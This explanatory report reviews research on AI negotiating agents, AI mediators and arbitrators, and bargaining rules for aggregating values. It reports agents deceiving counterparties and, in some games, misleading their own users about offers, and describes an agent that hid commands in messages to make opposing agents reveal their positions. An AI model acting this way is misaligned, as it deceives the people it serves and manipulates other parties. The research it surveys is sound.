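A principal who wants better terms can ask the delegate to be tough or pay for a better delegate. Project Deal, the office marketplace in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, allows a comparison of the two approaches. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market, one whose deals counted and three for research. In two of the four, each participant had an even chance of being represented by either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller one.

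Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku both as a seller and as a buyer. For the same item, Opus agents sold for 2.68 dollars more on average and bought for 2.45 dollars less, which are sizeable differences given the median price of 12 dollars. A Haiku agent sold one broken folding bike for 38 dollars, and an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for 65. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person, so getting better terms did not mean making fewer deals in this market.

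Participants had told Claude in a short interview how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Some asked for a friendly approach to avoid annoying their colleagues, and others asked for lowball opening offers. Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher. When Anthropic's researchers controlled for asking price, the gap shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid no less than other buyers.

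This suggests but does not prove that a tough tone adds little once the delegate has a number to aim for. People chose their own instructions, and those who asked for aggression may have had more valuable things to sell. The group was also small, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. The agents could follow instructions about style. When one participant asked his agent to negotiate in the style of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, it did so throughout.

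Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed in September with a more controlled market, in which employees at six offices swapped books through Claude agents. The researchers re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the choice of model affected outcomes more than the instructions did. The market's main weakness was that agents knew too little about what people liked to read, and a more stubborn agent would not have fixed that. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes research that also found differences between models in simulated consumer markets, where AI agents for buyers and merchants varied widely in skill.

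Two other projects give instructions a larger role. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for AI agents that then bought and sold on their behalf. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other, and they depended on who had written the instructions. The researchers call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goals "machine fluency" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Agentic interactions*, 2025), and they find that it varies with the kind of person giving the instructions.

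Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its own finding and this. Both can be true if clear instructions matter more than aggressive ones. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed people and drew out what each of them wanted, which may have helped those who would have written poor instructions themselves.

The largest collection of evidence on how instructions affect negotiating agents comes from a competition at MIT. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 253 people from more than 50 countries each wrote instructions for an agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The lease and the job offer each involved several issues, and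 both sides could gain by conceding on one issue in return for a concession on another.

An AI model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests. The ratings went with quite different results:

- Warm agents reached more deals. In the negotiations with several issues they also earned more points overall, but they earned fewer than other agents in the deals they did complete.
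- Dominant agents earned more in the deals they completed, at the expense of the total value the two sides created. The researchers found no significant effect on how often they reached a deal.

The competition therefore only partly supports the usual warning about toughness. Dominance was associated with a larger share, but the evidence that it led to fewer deals is indirect. The abstract of a later version of *Advancing AI Negotiations* links dominance with longer conversations, and longer conversations with failure to agree.

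These are correlations between the style of people's instructions and their results, and comparing only completed deals can mislead. Suppose a warm agent meets equal numbers of easy and stubborn opponents, and gets 60 from each easy one and 30 from each stubborn one. Its average deal is worth 45. A cold agent that also gets 60 from easy opponents but reaches no deal with stubborn ones has an average deal worth 60, although it never got better terms from anyone. The apparent disadvantage of warmth could therefore come partly from deals that other agents failed to reach.

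The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their negotiating positions, then pressed them with questions until they improved their offers. It ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left on the other side. The overall winner instructed its agent to prepare thoroughly, set a walk-away price and protect its plans from hidden commands like these. That agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, and left one of the best impressions of any agent.

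### When the principal stays involved

Most of these agents got their instructions in advance and then bargained alone. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user can talk to the agent during the negotiation. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games with eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one condition, the agent received a written description of its user's preferences. In the other, it had to consult a user, played by another AI model, who also had to approve the final deal.

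Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. They gained about 36% when bargaining over the price of a single item and 26% when dividing 100 dollars. The average gain was close to zero in two games where players divided several kinds of goods and finding mutually useful trades mattered more. Agents with users also took firmer positions, although their opening offers were milder in one of the games. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7% on average, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19%.

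To find the cause, Pan and colleagues added two kinds of less active user. A passive user who only gave replies like "I'll leave it to you" brought no gain. A user who gave guidance at the start and was passive afterwards brought a gain of 7%, about half the full effect. So most of the benefit came from what users told their agents, and a large part of it came from guidance given before the talks began.

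The agents also behaved worse when a user was present. Misleading or improper conduct towards the other side roughly doubled, and in 14.3% of games an agent misled its own user. One agent told the other side that it would turn to other buyers, though the game had none. Ana would be overstating her fallback if she made that claim herself, but here the agent made it up. Another told its user that the current offer was better than it was, which could push the user into accepting poor terms. An agent can therefore harden its user's position towards the other side while also making the user more willing to concede.

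This misconduct persisted with a passive user, unlike the higher payoffs, and it did not correlate with how well the agent did. That is mildly reassuring, since it gives principals no obvious reason to want a dishonest agent. But the category also includes mistakes, such as misstating the size of the other side's last concession, so an average over the whole category cannot show whether a well-timed lie about another buyer would get the agent a better deal.

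Pan and colleagues use the term "preference hardening" for a subtler kind of exaggeration, in which an agent presents something its user would merely like as something the user must have. Suppose Ana says she would prefer 60, and her delegate tells Ben it has no authority to accept less. Ben cannot tell this apart from a limit Ana really set, and neither can a researcher who reads only the messages between the two agents. A study of whether delegates harden positions therefore has to record what principals told them.

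Real people can shift the outcome in the opposite direction. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played the chip-trading game in groups of three, with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of help: an adviser that proposed trades the player could accept or ignore, a coach that commented on trades the player had thought of, and a delegate that traded on the player's behalf. On every turn, players could use the AI or act for themselves.

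People liked the adviser best, with 44% preferring it and 19% preferring the delegate. Yet groups gained significantly more in total only when they had access to the delegate. The AI's proposals created more joint value than people's own in all three games. But players with an adviser or coach often altered or ignored those proposals and went back to people's usual cautious trades, which Zhu and colleagues call a human filter.

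Players who were not using the AI themselves gained 21.6% more when others delegated to it, because the delegates offered better trades. The delegates' results therefore did not come at other players' expense. The evidence that people gain individually from delegating is weaker, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

The difference from Pan and colleagues' results may come from the users. Their simulated users had fixed preferences and never saw the messages between the agents, while Zhu and colleagues' participants were dealing with other people and had ordinary ideas about what makes a sensible offer. The games also differed, since dividing a fixed sum rewards pushing harder and the chip game rewards finding good trades. The fixed-sum games are closer to a dispute like Ana and Ben's. Their results suggest that Ana would do better by briefing her delegate properly than by just watching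 it work.

### What these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments followed principals over many rounds as they made their agents tougher in response to the other side's. The MIT competition came closest, because participants could practise against one another's agents and revise their instructions after a preliminary round. But each negotiation was a one-off, and the scoring discouraged a race to be toughest by rewarding joint value and a good impression as well as the agent's own share. Vaccaro and colleagues call for research on agents that meet repeatedly and remember past encounters.

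Firms could still plausibly race to make their agents more stubborn. Liang and Xu found almost no breakdowns, but they gave all their agents similar instructions. If many firms learned that opposing agents usually settle, each would have a reason to tell its own agent to hold out for more. Deal rates could then fall, much as two partners who both commit to 70 end up with nothing. So the high deal rates in today's experiments are a poor guide to a market where principals have had time to adapt.

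Competition to harden agents may be limited, because principals have to notice that they are getting poor terms before they respond, and in Project Deal they mostly did not. People rated the fairness of deals by the weaker and stronger models almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one mixed market and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. A company that handles thousands of contracts could detect a difference of a few per cent in its records, so large firms would probably push for harder agents before individuals did.

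Researchers have studied threats even less. The agents in these experiments were mostly buying, selling or dividing goods, and the worst they could do to each other was refuse to deal. None could threaten anything like Ana's pointless lawsuit, so it is unclear whether a delegate would propose such a threat unprompted, carry one out on instruction, or give in to one from the other side.

Researchers would not find it hard to test the race directly. They could pay people only for what their own agents obtain, let them rewrite their agents' instructions after every round, and track shares and failed talks separately. They could also vary whether each side sees the other's instructions before writing its own.

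## AI mediators and arbitrators between two parties

Ana and Ben may each tell a mediator or arbitrator things they would hide from each other. How much either gains by being stubborn then depends on how the mediator or arbitrator uses that information.

### What a neutral can change

A mediator can control what each side learns about the other. Suppose Ana has demanded 70 but would settle for 50. If she proposes 50 herself, Ben may conclude that she would take even less. If she tells a mediator in confidence, the mediator can keep it from Ben unless he is also willing to settle for 50. This makes it safer to be flexible, although it cannot move someone who really will not accept less than 70. A mediator can also influence what people know about their own interests. Gottardi and Mezzetti's *Mediation Design* studies a mediator who gives a buyer and a seller "reality checks" by controlling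 what each learns about the deal's value to them, and then proposes a price.

When a dispute covers several issues, a neutral third party can propose trades. In the earlier example with coffee and tea, anyone who knew both partners' tastes could suggest that Ana take the coffee and Ben the tea. Computers can find such trades in disputes too complicated for people to search by hand. A dispute over 100 linked yes-or-no issues has about 10³⁰ possible settlements. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, calculate that a program needs only about 335 million evaluations if the issues fall into five groups of 20, connected through six shared issues. But the search relies on what the parties say they want. Ana got an extra 25 kilos of tea by lying about her tastes, and a faster search would not have prevented that.

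A mediator or arbitrator can also apply a formula to divide the surplus, or refuse to. The Nash formula rewards Ana for overstating her fallback. A mediator who declines to suggest any split removes this reward but leaves the parties to bargain as before, so Ana can still get Ben to accept her demand for 70 by truly committing to it.

### Improving a deal after the price is fixed

The clearest evidence that an AI neutral can create value comes from Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. An information fiduciary is a third party that may not use what people tell it against them. The experiment had 344 participants, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. The seller played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer played the owner of a small business. In half of the experiment, the pair's own agreement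 was final. In the other half, the procedure continued as follows:

1. An AI agent running on GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It had the agreement and the transcript of the talks, but not the confidential instructions that described each person's role.
2. A second agent read both interviews and drafted a revised agreement.
3. Each person accepted or rejected the draft without consulting the other. It replaced the original only if both accepted.

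Both people accepted the draft in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. The AI kept the pair's price in 73 of the drafts and lowered it in the other two. It also added terms on matters such as the closing date, the payment method and help with the transfer. Every draft contained such terms, while only 12 of the 75 pairs had included anything besides a price in their own agreement. People who had dealt with the AI rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the other group, and also thought the agreement was fairer.

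Older software did much worse at this stage. Yang and Nyarko describe a study of a web-based system in which 163 pairs had reached agreements that could be improved, and only 21 of them ended up with a better one. Its users had to reopen the negotiation themselves, whereas the AI wrote the new agreement and the parties only had to accept or reject it.

Participants had little reason to lie to the AI. A buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it before the price is settled, because the seller could use it to charge more. She can mention it safely afterwards, since nobody can change the price without her consent. Yang and Nyarko support this reasoning by citing an auction experiment in which suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred, and that location was also the cheapest for them. Only 42% of bidders recommended it before the auction, when doing so could push down the price, but 94%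 of winning suppliers recommended it afterwards. The bonus scheme in the domain experiment also discouraged rivalry, because it paid up to 3 dollars for a good agreement and participants were told that they were not competing with their partner.

The parties still had a small reason to lie. Suppose a quick closing would help the buyer and make no difference to the seller. The seller could tell the AI that it would be a great inconvenience, in the hope of getting something in return. Yang and Nyarko asked nobody to exaggerate and did not measure whether people who overstated their needs got better terms.

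The design also let a stubborn party keep whatever it had already won, such as a high price, because the original agreement became the fallback for the second stage. A negotiator who expects such a stage could therefore concentrate on the price first and cooperate on everything else later.

The gains are less certain than the acceptance rate suggests. The experiment did not score the agreements objectively, so the evidence that both sides were better off is that they accepted the changes and said they were satisfied. Some of that satisfaction may have come from an interviewer's attention, which the other group did not get.

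### Mediating an angry dispute

The web-domain pairs had already agreed when the AI stepped in, but Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, added an AI mediator to a dispute that often ended without agreement. In the study, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the buyer. The buyer wanted a refund because the wrong jersey had arrived, while the seller believed the buyer had misread the listing. Each had also posted a bad review of the other. They had to settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies.

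Before the talks, each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered. The sellers then had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were online workers without professional training. In the AI mediator, a smaller model monitored the conversation and decided when to intervene, and GPT-5 wrote the messages. All the mediators could see how both sides had divided their points.

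| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| None | 59 | 54% | – |
| Human | 50 | 58% | 7% |

The differences in the rate of failed talks are small enough to be due to chance. The evidence on emotion is stronger. Hale and Gratch used a language model to score the sellers' messages for anger, fear and sadness. The combined score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI intervened. It did not change significantly after human mediators intervened, or at comparable moments in the talks without a mediator. The model's anger ratings agreed only moderately with people's, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

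The AI also seems to have been better at finding trades. Its advantage over the human mediators grew as the two sides' priorities diverged, which is when trades can help both. This pattern was statistically significant for the sellers' scores but narrowly missed significance for both sides' combined scores. The AI's suggestions were also more concrete. It might propose that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the shipping, while a typical human mediator told both sides they would have to compromise.

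Lying to this mediator would have gained the sellers little, because their bonus depended on the points they had stated. A seller who falsely claimed to care most about an apology would have earned money for getting an apology and little for avoiding the refund. A seller could still have raised the bonus by putting points on whatever seemed easiest to win, and the researchers could not have detected this because they had no independent measure of what people really wanted. The buyer was an AI with fixed preferences. Nobody tested whether either side could get a better settlement by exaggerating.

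Both experiments therefore provide evidence that AI mediators create value, but no evidence on whether they resist manipulation. The two abilities could conflict, because a mediator that responds closely to what each side says it needs will find more good trades when people are honest, but may give more away when they are not. To test this, researchers could assign each participant a secret payoff table, pay them according to it, and let them tell the mediator whatever they liked, then compare the earnings of people who exaggerated with those of people who did not.

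### When a mediator helps against obstinate parties

John Dunlop, a labour mediator and former US Secretary of Labor, described a problem that arises near the end of hard talks. Both sides might accept a compromise, but neither wants to propose it for fear of seeming willing to give up everything. His solution was for the mediator to ask each side in private whether it would accept the compromise, and to announce a deal if both say yes.

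In *Mediation in Reputational Bargaining*, Fanning (2021) extends Abreu and Gul's model, in which flexible parties imitate obstinate ones. He shows that mediation helps only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both parties have accepted a deal.

Suppose Ana and Ben each demand 75, and a mediator privately asks both whether they would accept 50. If Ana says yes and no deal follows, she knows Ben said no. If flexible people always say yes, she can conclude that he is obstinate, so she gives in at once and takes 25. But then a flexible Ben should say no too, because a flexible Ana would give him 75 instead of 50. Fanning proves that people cannot get around this by sometimes saying yes and sometimes no. The results are the same as without a mediator.

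The mediator can solve the problem by sometimes staying silent even when both sides say yes, because Ana can then no longer be sure what silence means. If each side has a 25% chance of being obstinate, the mediator can announce a deal in 79% of the cases where both say yes. After a silence, Ana then sees about a 62% chance that Ben is obstinate, instead of 100%. This gives her a reason to hold out for a while, so a flexible Ben cannot count on getting 75 quickly if he says no.

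Fanning (2019), in *Mediation in reputational bargaining*, an earlier version of the paper, gives these payoffs for a flexible party when both demand 75 out of 100:

| Chance that each side is obstinate | Chance of an announcement if both say yes | Payoff without a mediator | Payoff with a mediator | Payoff if types were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79% | 25 | 40 | 44 |
| 50% | 38% | 25 | 30 | 38 |

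A mediator helps less when obstinacy is more common. In *Optimal Dynamic Mediation* (Fanning, 2023), the best possible mediator improves on unmediated talks only if the chance of obstinacy is lower than the share each party would get in its preferred agreement. If each party demands 75, the chance must be below 75%. Larger demands make mediation more useful because a flexible party gets less by giving in to them, and so has more to gain by telling the mediator the truth.

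The 2019 version also finds that a mediator can help in more cases when the parties dislike risk or have several issues to settle. In unmediated talks, each side sometimes wins and sometimes gives in. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an even chance of getting all the coffee and tea. Ana values a kilo of coffee at 3 and a kilo of tea at 1, so the gamble is worth 200 to her on average. Getting just the coffee for certain would be worth 300 to her, and Ben would gain as much from getting the tea. A mediator who replaces the gamble with this trade makes both better off, even before counting any time saved.

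The best mediator in Fanning's model asks both sides for their private information immediately but waits before suggesting terms. She speeds up deals between two flexible parties and initially delays any that involve an obstinate one. She can penalize someone who pretends to be obstinate only by delaying a deal, because she cannot take anything away from them. Mediation therefore makes bluffing less attractive, but a party that truly cannot compromise still gets its demand once a flexible opponent gives in. An arbitrator who can impose outcomes does strictly better, but sometimes has to impose disagreement, which may be hard to enforce if both sides would rather make a deal.

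These results depend on why the parties are stuck. Dunlop's method can work without random silence if the parties are hiding what a deal is worth to them. Fanning describes a model in which buyers offer a price of 1 and sellers insist on 4. A buyer who values the item at 3 and a seller whose cost is 2 would never agree on either price, but both would accept a mediator's suggestion of 2.5. The mediator makes possible a deal that could not otherwise happen, whereas two flexible parties in the reputational model would eventually have settled anyway.

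Fanning advises against rewarding mediators for early agreements, because a mediator who always announces a possible deal makes the private questions useless. An AI mediator trained to maximize the settlement rate might do the same. But a program should follow a rule of withholding the announcement at random more reliably than a person, since both parties could inspect its code.

A developer might instead want an AI mediator to judge who is bluffing and tell the other side. Fanning reports a result by Basak about a mediator who has independent evidence of whether a party is committed to its demand. Releasing perfect evidence eliminates needless delay, but releasing moderately reliable evidence can leave the parties worse off than releasing none. An AI that detects bluffs fairly well could therefore do more harm by sharing its guesses than by withholding them.

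Mediators who have no evidence of their own depend on honest reports and have little to offer in return. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies this problem for competing firms that set prices. In the paper's main example, no mediator can get firms to share useful information about their private costs, but one can sometimes get them to share information about demand.

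In a laboratory experiment, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had people play a conflict game in which, in theory, a mediator should produce more peaceful settlements. They found no increase, even when the mediator was a computer running the theoretically optimal program. Participants were only slightly dishonest, and each lost little by lying, but together their lies caused significantly more conflict. Fanning's game is different, but his protocol also relies on flexible parties telling the mediator the truth.

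Human mediation often does better than this in practice. In a randomized study of custody disputes that Fanning cites, 89% of the parents who received mediation settled out of court, compared with 28% of the others. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2021) analysed tens of thousands of used-car negotiations between businesses and found that the best mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst. They succeeded by helping buyers and sellers agree sooner, and did not press parties who disagreed to keep going. Mediators may help in ways these models leave out, such as calming people down, as the AI in the jersey dispute seems to have done.

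### Splitting the difference

Holding out does not work by itself on an arbitrator, but the parties' claims can still affect the award. Suppose the arbitrator thinks Ana should get v, Ana claims a, and Ben proposes that she get b. If the arbitrator gives a weight of w to the midpoint of the two claims, the award is

(1 − w) × v + w × (a + b)/2

Each extra unit that Ana claims raises her award by w/2. If w is one half, she gains a quarter of a unit for every unit she exaggerates. If the arbitrator's own view is 50 and Ben honestly proposes 50, Ana can claim all 100 and get 62.5. Ben can cancel this by proposing that she get nothing, which brings the award back to 50. The arbitrator then learns nothing from either claim, and anyone who makes a reasonable claim against an unreasonable opponent loses out.

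The same rule discourages concessions before the hearing. If Ana lowers her demand from 90 to 70 during settlement talks and the arbitrator later uses 70 as her claim, she receives 5 units less than if she had stayed at 90. Even someone who wants to settle therefore has a reason to hold an extreme position.

If the arbitrator gives less weight to absurd claims, Ana gains by exaggerating only until she loses credibility. An arbitrator could remove the reward for exaggerating entirely by deciding on a figure before looking at either claim and keeping to it.

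### Final offers

Final-offer arbitration is meant to discourage extreme claims. Each side submits an offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of them rather than a compromise. An extreme offer is risky because it makes the arbitrator more likely to choose the other side's. Major League Baseball uses the method for pay disputes between players and owners, according to the University of Arkansas' *Arbitration Disputants Should Share Bids before Decisions on How Much to Invest*.

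Each party in final-offer arbitration risks having the other's offer chosen, but this risk does not bring the offers together. *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1983) assumes that the arbitrator chooses whichever offer is closer to a settlement they privately consider fair. The parties do not know this settlement, but they agree on how likely each possible value is. For most common distributions, the equilibrium offers are at least two standard deviations apart.

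To see why, let F(x) be the probability that the arbitrator's view of Ana's fair share is below x, and let f(x) be the corresponding density. Ana wins if the arbitrator's view is above the midpoint of the offers, m = (a + b)/2. Her average award is

b × F(m) + a × (1 − F(m))

She chooses a to maximize this, and Ben chooses b to minimize it. At the best choices, neither can gain from a small change, which gives two conditions:

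(a − b) × f(m)/2 = 1 − F(m)

(a − b) × f(m)/2 = F(m)

The left-hand sides are equal, so F(m) must be one half. Trainor points out in *Final-Offer Arbitration* that the midpoint of the offers is therefore the median of the arbitrator's possible views. Substituting one half into either condition gives a gap of 1/f(m) between the offers. For a normal distribution, the gap is √(2π) standard deviations, or about 2.5.

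Suppose the parties expect the arbitrator's view to be around 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Ana offers about 62.5 and Ben about 37.5. If she asked for one unit more, she would gain that unit in the half of cases she wins, or 0.5 on average. But her chance of winning would fall by about 2 percentage points, and because the offers are 25 units apart, that would lower her average award by the same 0.5.

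Final-offer arbitration still protects an honest party better than splitting the difference does. If Ben offers 50, Ana's best offer is about 65, which gives her 53.4 on average. If she claimed all 100, she would win less than 1% of the time. Under the midpoint rule with a weight of one half, the same claim against an honest Ben got her 62.5.

*An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (2015) describes a result by Dickinson that optimistic parties make offers that are further apart. In the example, if Ana expects the arbitrator's view to be around 55 and Ben expects it to be around 45, the gap between their offers grows from 25 to about 39. Rabow (1985), in *Response to "Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration"*, found final-offer arbitration very effective under different assumptions about how arbitrators decide.

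Brams and Merrill later proposed a remedy in *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*. As Armstrong (2004) explains, the closer offer still wins if the arbitrator's view lies between the two offers, but if both offers are on the same side of that view, the view becomes the award. Ana can now make a modest offer without giving up a possible windfall, because if the arbitrator thinks she deserves more than either offer, she gets that larger amount. When the distribution is symmetric and has a single peak, both parties offer the median. But such refinements have not greatly increased how often parties settle by themselves.

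Field evidence on final offers comes largely from public-sector pay. In a 1984 study of police wage disputes in New Jersey, the economists Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom found that arbitrators chose the union's offer about two thirds of the time. They attributed this to the unions' more cautious offers, not to bias in their favour. The model above produces a similar pattern. If Ana offers 55 instead of 62.5, she wins about 65% of the time, but her average award falls from 50 to 48.8. A high success rate can therefore mean that a party is asking for too little. It does not show whether the rule made either side more moderate than ordinary arbitration would have. Testing that would require comparing claims in similar disputes under both rules.

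### What arbitration bodies use now

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator is the most prominent system in use, and it does not follow a final-offer rule. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, it now handles commercial as well as construction cases, provided there are only two parties. The parties check the AI's summaries of their claims and can comment on its account of the case, but they never see its analysis of the main issues or its draft award.

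Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not yet led to an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association has since reported early results in which cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. These figures do not measure whether an inflated claim changes the award.

Most of the moves in this report should have less effect on such an arbitrator than on one who applies the Nash formula. A dispute over unpaid construction work should be decided on the contract and the evidence, not on what the builder would get if talks failed or how much the builder fears losing. The size of the claim could still have an effect. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) says that developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. If the human arbitrators who wrote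 those awards tended to split the difference, the AI may have learned to do the same. The association could test this conjecture by giving the system the same case several times with different amounts claimed.

Other institutions have been more cautious. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that JAMS, a competitor, offers AI transcription and has issued guidelines for disputes about AI systems. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) surveyed nine bodies and found that some, but not all, had published guidance on AI. In January 2026, the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the state Assembly. A court in Québec has set aside an award because the arbitrator relied on legal authorities that an AI had invented. Wolters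 Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first ruling of its kind.

### If the parties can predict the ruling

The American Arbitration Association also sells a Resolution Simulator, announced in March 2026, that applies its AI arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and returns a simulated decision (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The association suggests using it to develop a legal or negotiation strategy. Quinn Emanuel considers predictability one of the AI arbitrator's attractions.

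We can infer from the models above that predictable rulings should reduce intransigence under a final-offer rule. The gap between equilibrium offers is proportional to the uncertainty about the arbitrator's view, so reducing the standard deviation from 10 to 2 would shrink the gap from 25 units to 5. Each side would know that an exaggerated offer was almost certain to lose.

This works only if both sides can predict the arbitrator's view. Suppose Ana has learned from a simulator that it is 50, while Ben still thinks it could easily be 40 or 60 and offers 37.5. Ana can offer 62 and be sure of winning, because 62 is slightly closer to 50 than 37.5 is. She gains 12 units by knowing the arbitrator's view when Ben does not.

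Predictability is more dangerous if the arbitrator can make any award and gives some weight to what the parties claim. Ana could submit the same case to a simulator with claims of 60, 70, 80 and 90, see where the simulated award stops rising, and then make the largest claim that still increases the award. With a human arbitrator, she could only guess how much exaggeration would be tolerated. The association could prevent this by limiting how often a party can run the same case, or by withholding the amounts claimed from the AI until it has reached its own figure.

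In practice, Ana's forecast would be less exact than this, because the simulator has only her side of the case, while in a real arbitration Ben would reply and a human would review the draft. Ana can also decline to arbitrate if she and Ben have no prior agreement to do so. If she expects to get 70 by holding out but learns that the arbitrator would probably award her 50, she has no reason to consent.

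## AI systems that combine the values of many people

Ana and Ben can each refuse to sign an agreement they dislike, but most people affected by an AI system cannot veto how it behaves. A company trains one chatbot, and millions of users live with the way it handles medical questions or political arguments. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues for democratic control of AI decisions that affect whole societies, and describes early efforts by Meta and Anthropic as promising. Any such process needs an aggregator to turn many people's stated preferences into one policy. People then have a reason to state their preferences intransigently, even if they cannot block the result.

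### Nash bargaining as a goal for AI

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) asks whose values an artificial general intelligence (an AI that can do most of what people can) should serve. Serving only its builders could make them dictators, while following a simple majority would let 51% of people override everyone else. John would rather align it with a process that responds to everything each person values and how much they value it, and mentions bargaining theory as one attempt at this ideal.

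The Nash solution extends easily to many people. The product now includes each person's gain over the default, which is the group's disagreement point.

The rule is attractive partly because it is still scale invariant, so nobody has to compare different people's utilities. It also considers only options that leave nobody worse off than under the default, so everyone has a reason to take part.

The Nash solution also favours compromises that a majority vote would not produce. Suppose most people want to spread nature to other planets, but 1% worry that wild animals would suffer there. The majority could ignore the 1% in a vote. The Nash solution would probably favour spreading plants without animals, if the majority liked that nearly as much.

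### What people consider a good compromise

An experiment suggests that people find this kind of compromise intuitive. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked American adults to advise an imaginary health department. Each question described three equally large groups and three proposals, and participants chose the "best compromise". In one question about cutting the cost of a medical visit, one proposal saved the three groups $1, $101 and $101, and another saved each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

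Each version of the study had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers to questions where the Nash product and the sum favored different options. Participants who saw only the numbers chose the Nash option 116 times and the option with the largest sum 37 times. In the versions with charts, participants chose the Nash option between 145 and 165 times, even when the only chart was designed to make the largest sum stand out. The Nash product also did better than a rule that helps the worst-off group and a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality.

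People seem to have found the numbers hard to follow without charts. On questions where both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% of answers given without charts matched it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, so the results with charts are more informative. Moore and colleagues also gave the questions to GPT-4, then a leading model, which favoured the Nash option even more strongly than people did.

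This is good evidence about how onlookers judge a compromise between strangers, but weaker evidence about whether an AI should use the rule. Every group had the same default, and participants knew exactly what each proposal was worth to each group, so nobody could gain by being content with the default or by lying. The choice of rule may also matter less often than the experiment suggests. The two rules gave different results in only 0.8% of the scenarios from which Moore and colleagues drew these questions, and in 0.7% of cases in the Moral Machine data on dilemmas for self-driving cars. But that share depends heavily on the payoffs, and it rose to 17% when the researchers drew them at random from 1 to 101.

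### Bargaining between moral theories

Philosophers have applied the same rule to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The usual advice is to rate each option under each theory, weight the ratings by how likely each theory is to be true, and add them up. Adding the ratings requires a common scale for theories that may have nothing in common. It also lets a very unlikely theory dominate if the stakes are enormous according to that theory, a problem known as fanaticism.

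*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) explores treating moral theories as parties to a bargain. Each theory's probability is its bargaining weight, used as an exponent in the Nash product. This method does not require the theories to share a common scale.

They do need a default, but the analogy with Ana and Ben fails here. If Ana and Ben don't agree, their account stays frozen. Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that one simply has to choose a default that produces sensible results. An AI developer seeking a bargain among all of humanity would face much the same choice, which can determine the outcome.

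### The power of being content with the default

Participants in the discussion of John's essay raised this problem with an example. One worldview cares about suffering everywhere, and another cares mainly about what happens locally. They must choose between options A and B. The default could be the world's present course or the worst possible outcome:

| Default | Gains from A | Gains from B | Product for A | Product for B |
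|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | 2 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 20 | 24 |
| Worst possible outcome | 10,002 and 12 | 10,004 and 8 | 120,024 | 80,032 |

The Nash product is higher for B when the default is the present course, and higher for A when the default is the worst outcome. Under both defaults, the first worldview ranks B above A by 2 units and the second ranks A above B by 4. The result changes because the Nash product depends on proportional changes in each worldview's gain. Measured from the present course, choosing B over A doubles the first worldview's gain. Measured from the worst outcome, it adds only 0.02%, because avoiding that outcome already provides nearly all of this worldview's possible gain. The worldview that rates the worst outcome as more terrible therefore loses almost all its influence over the choice between A and B.

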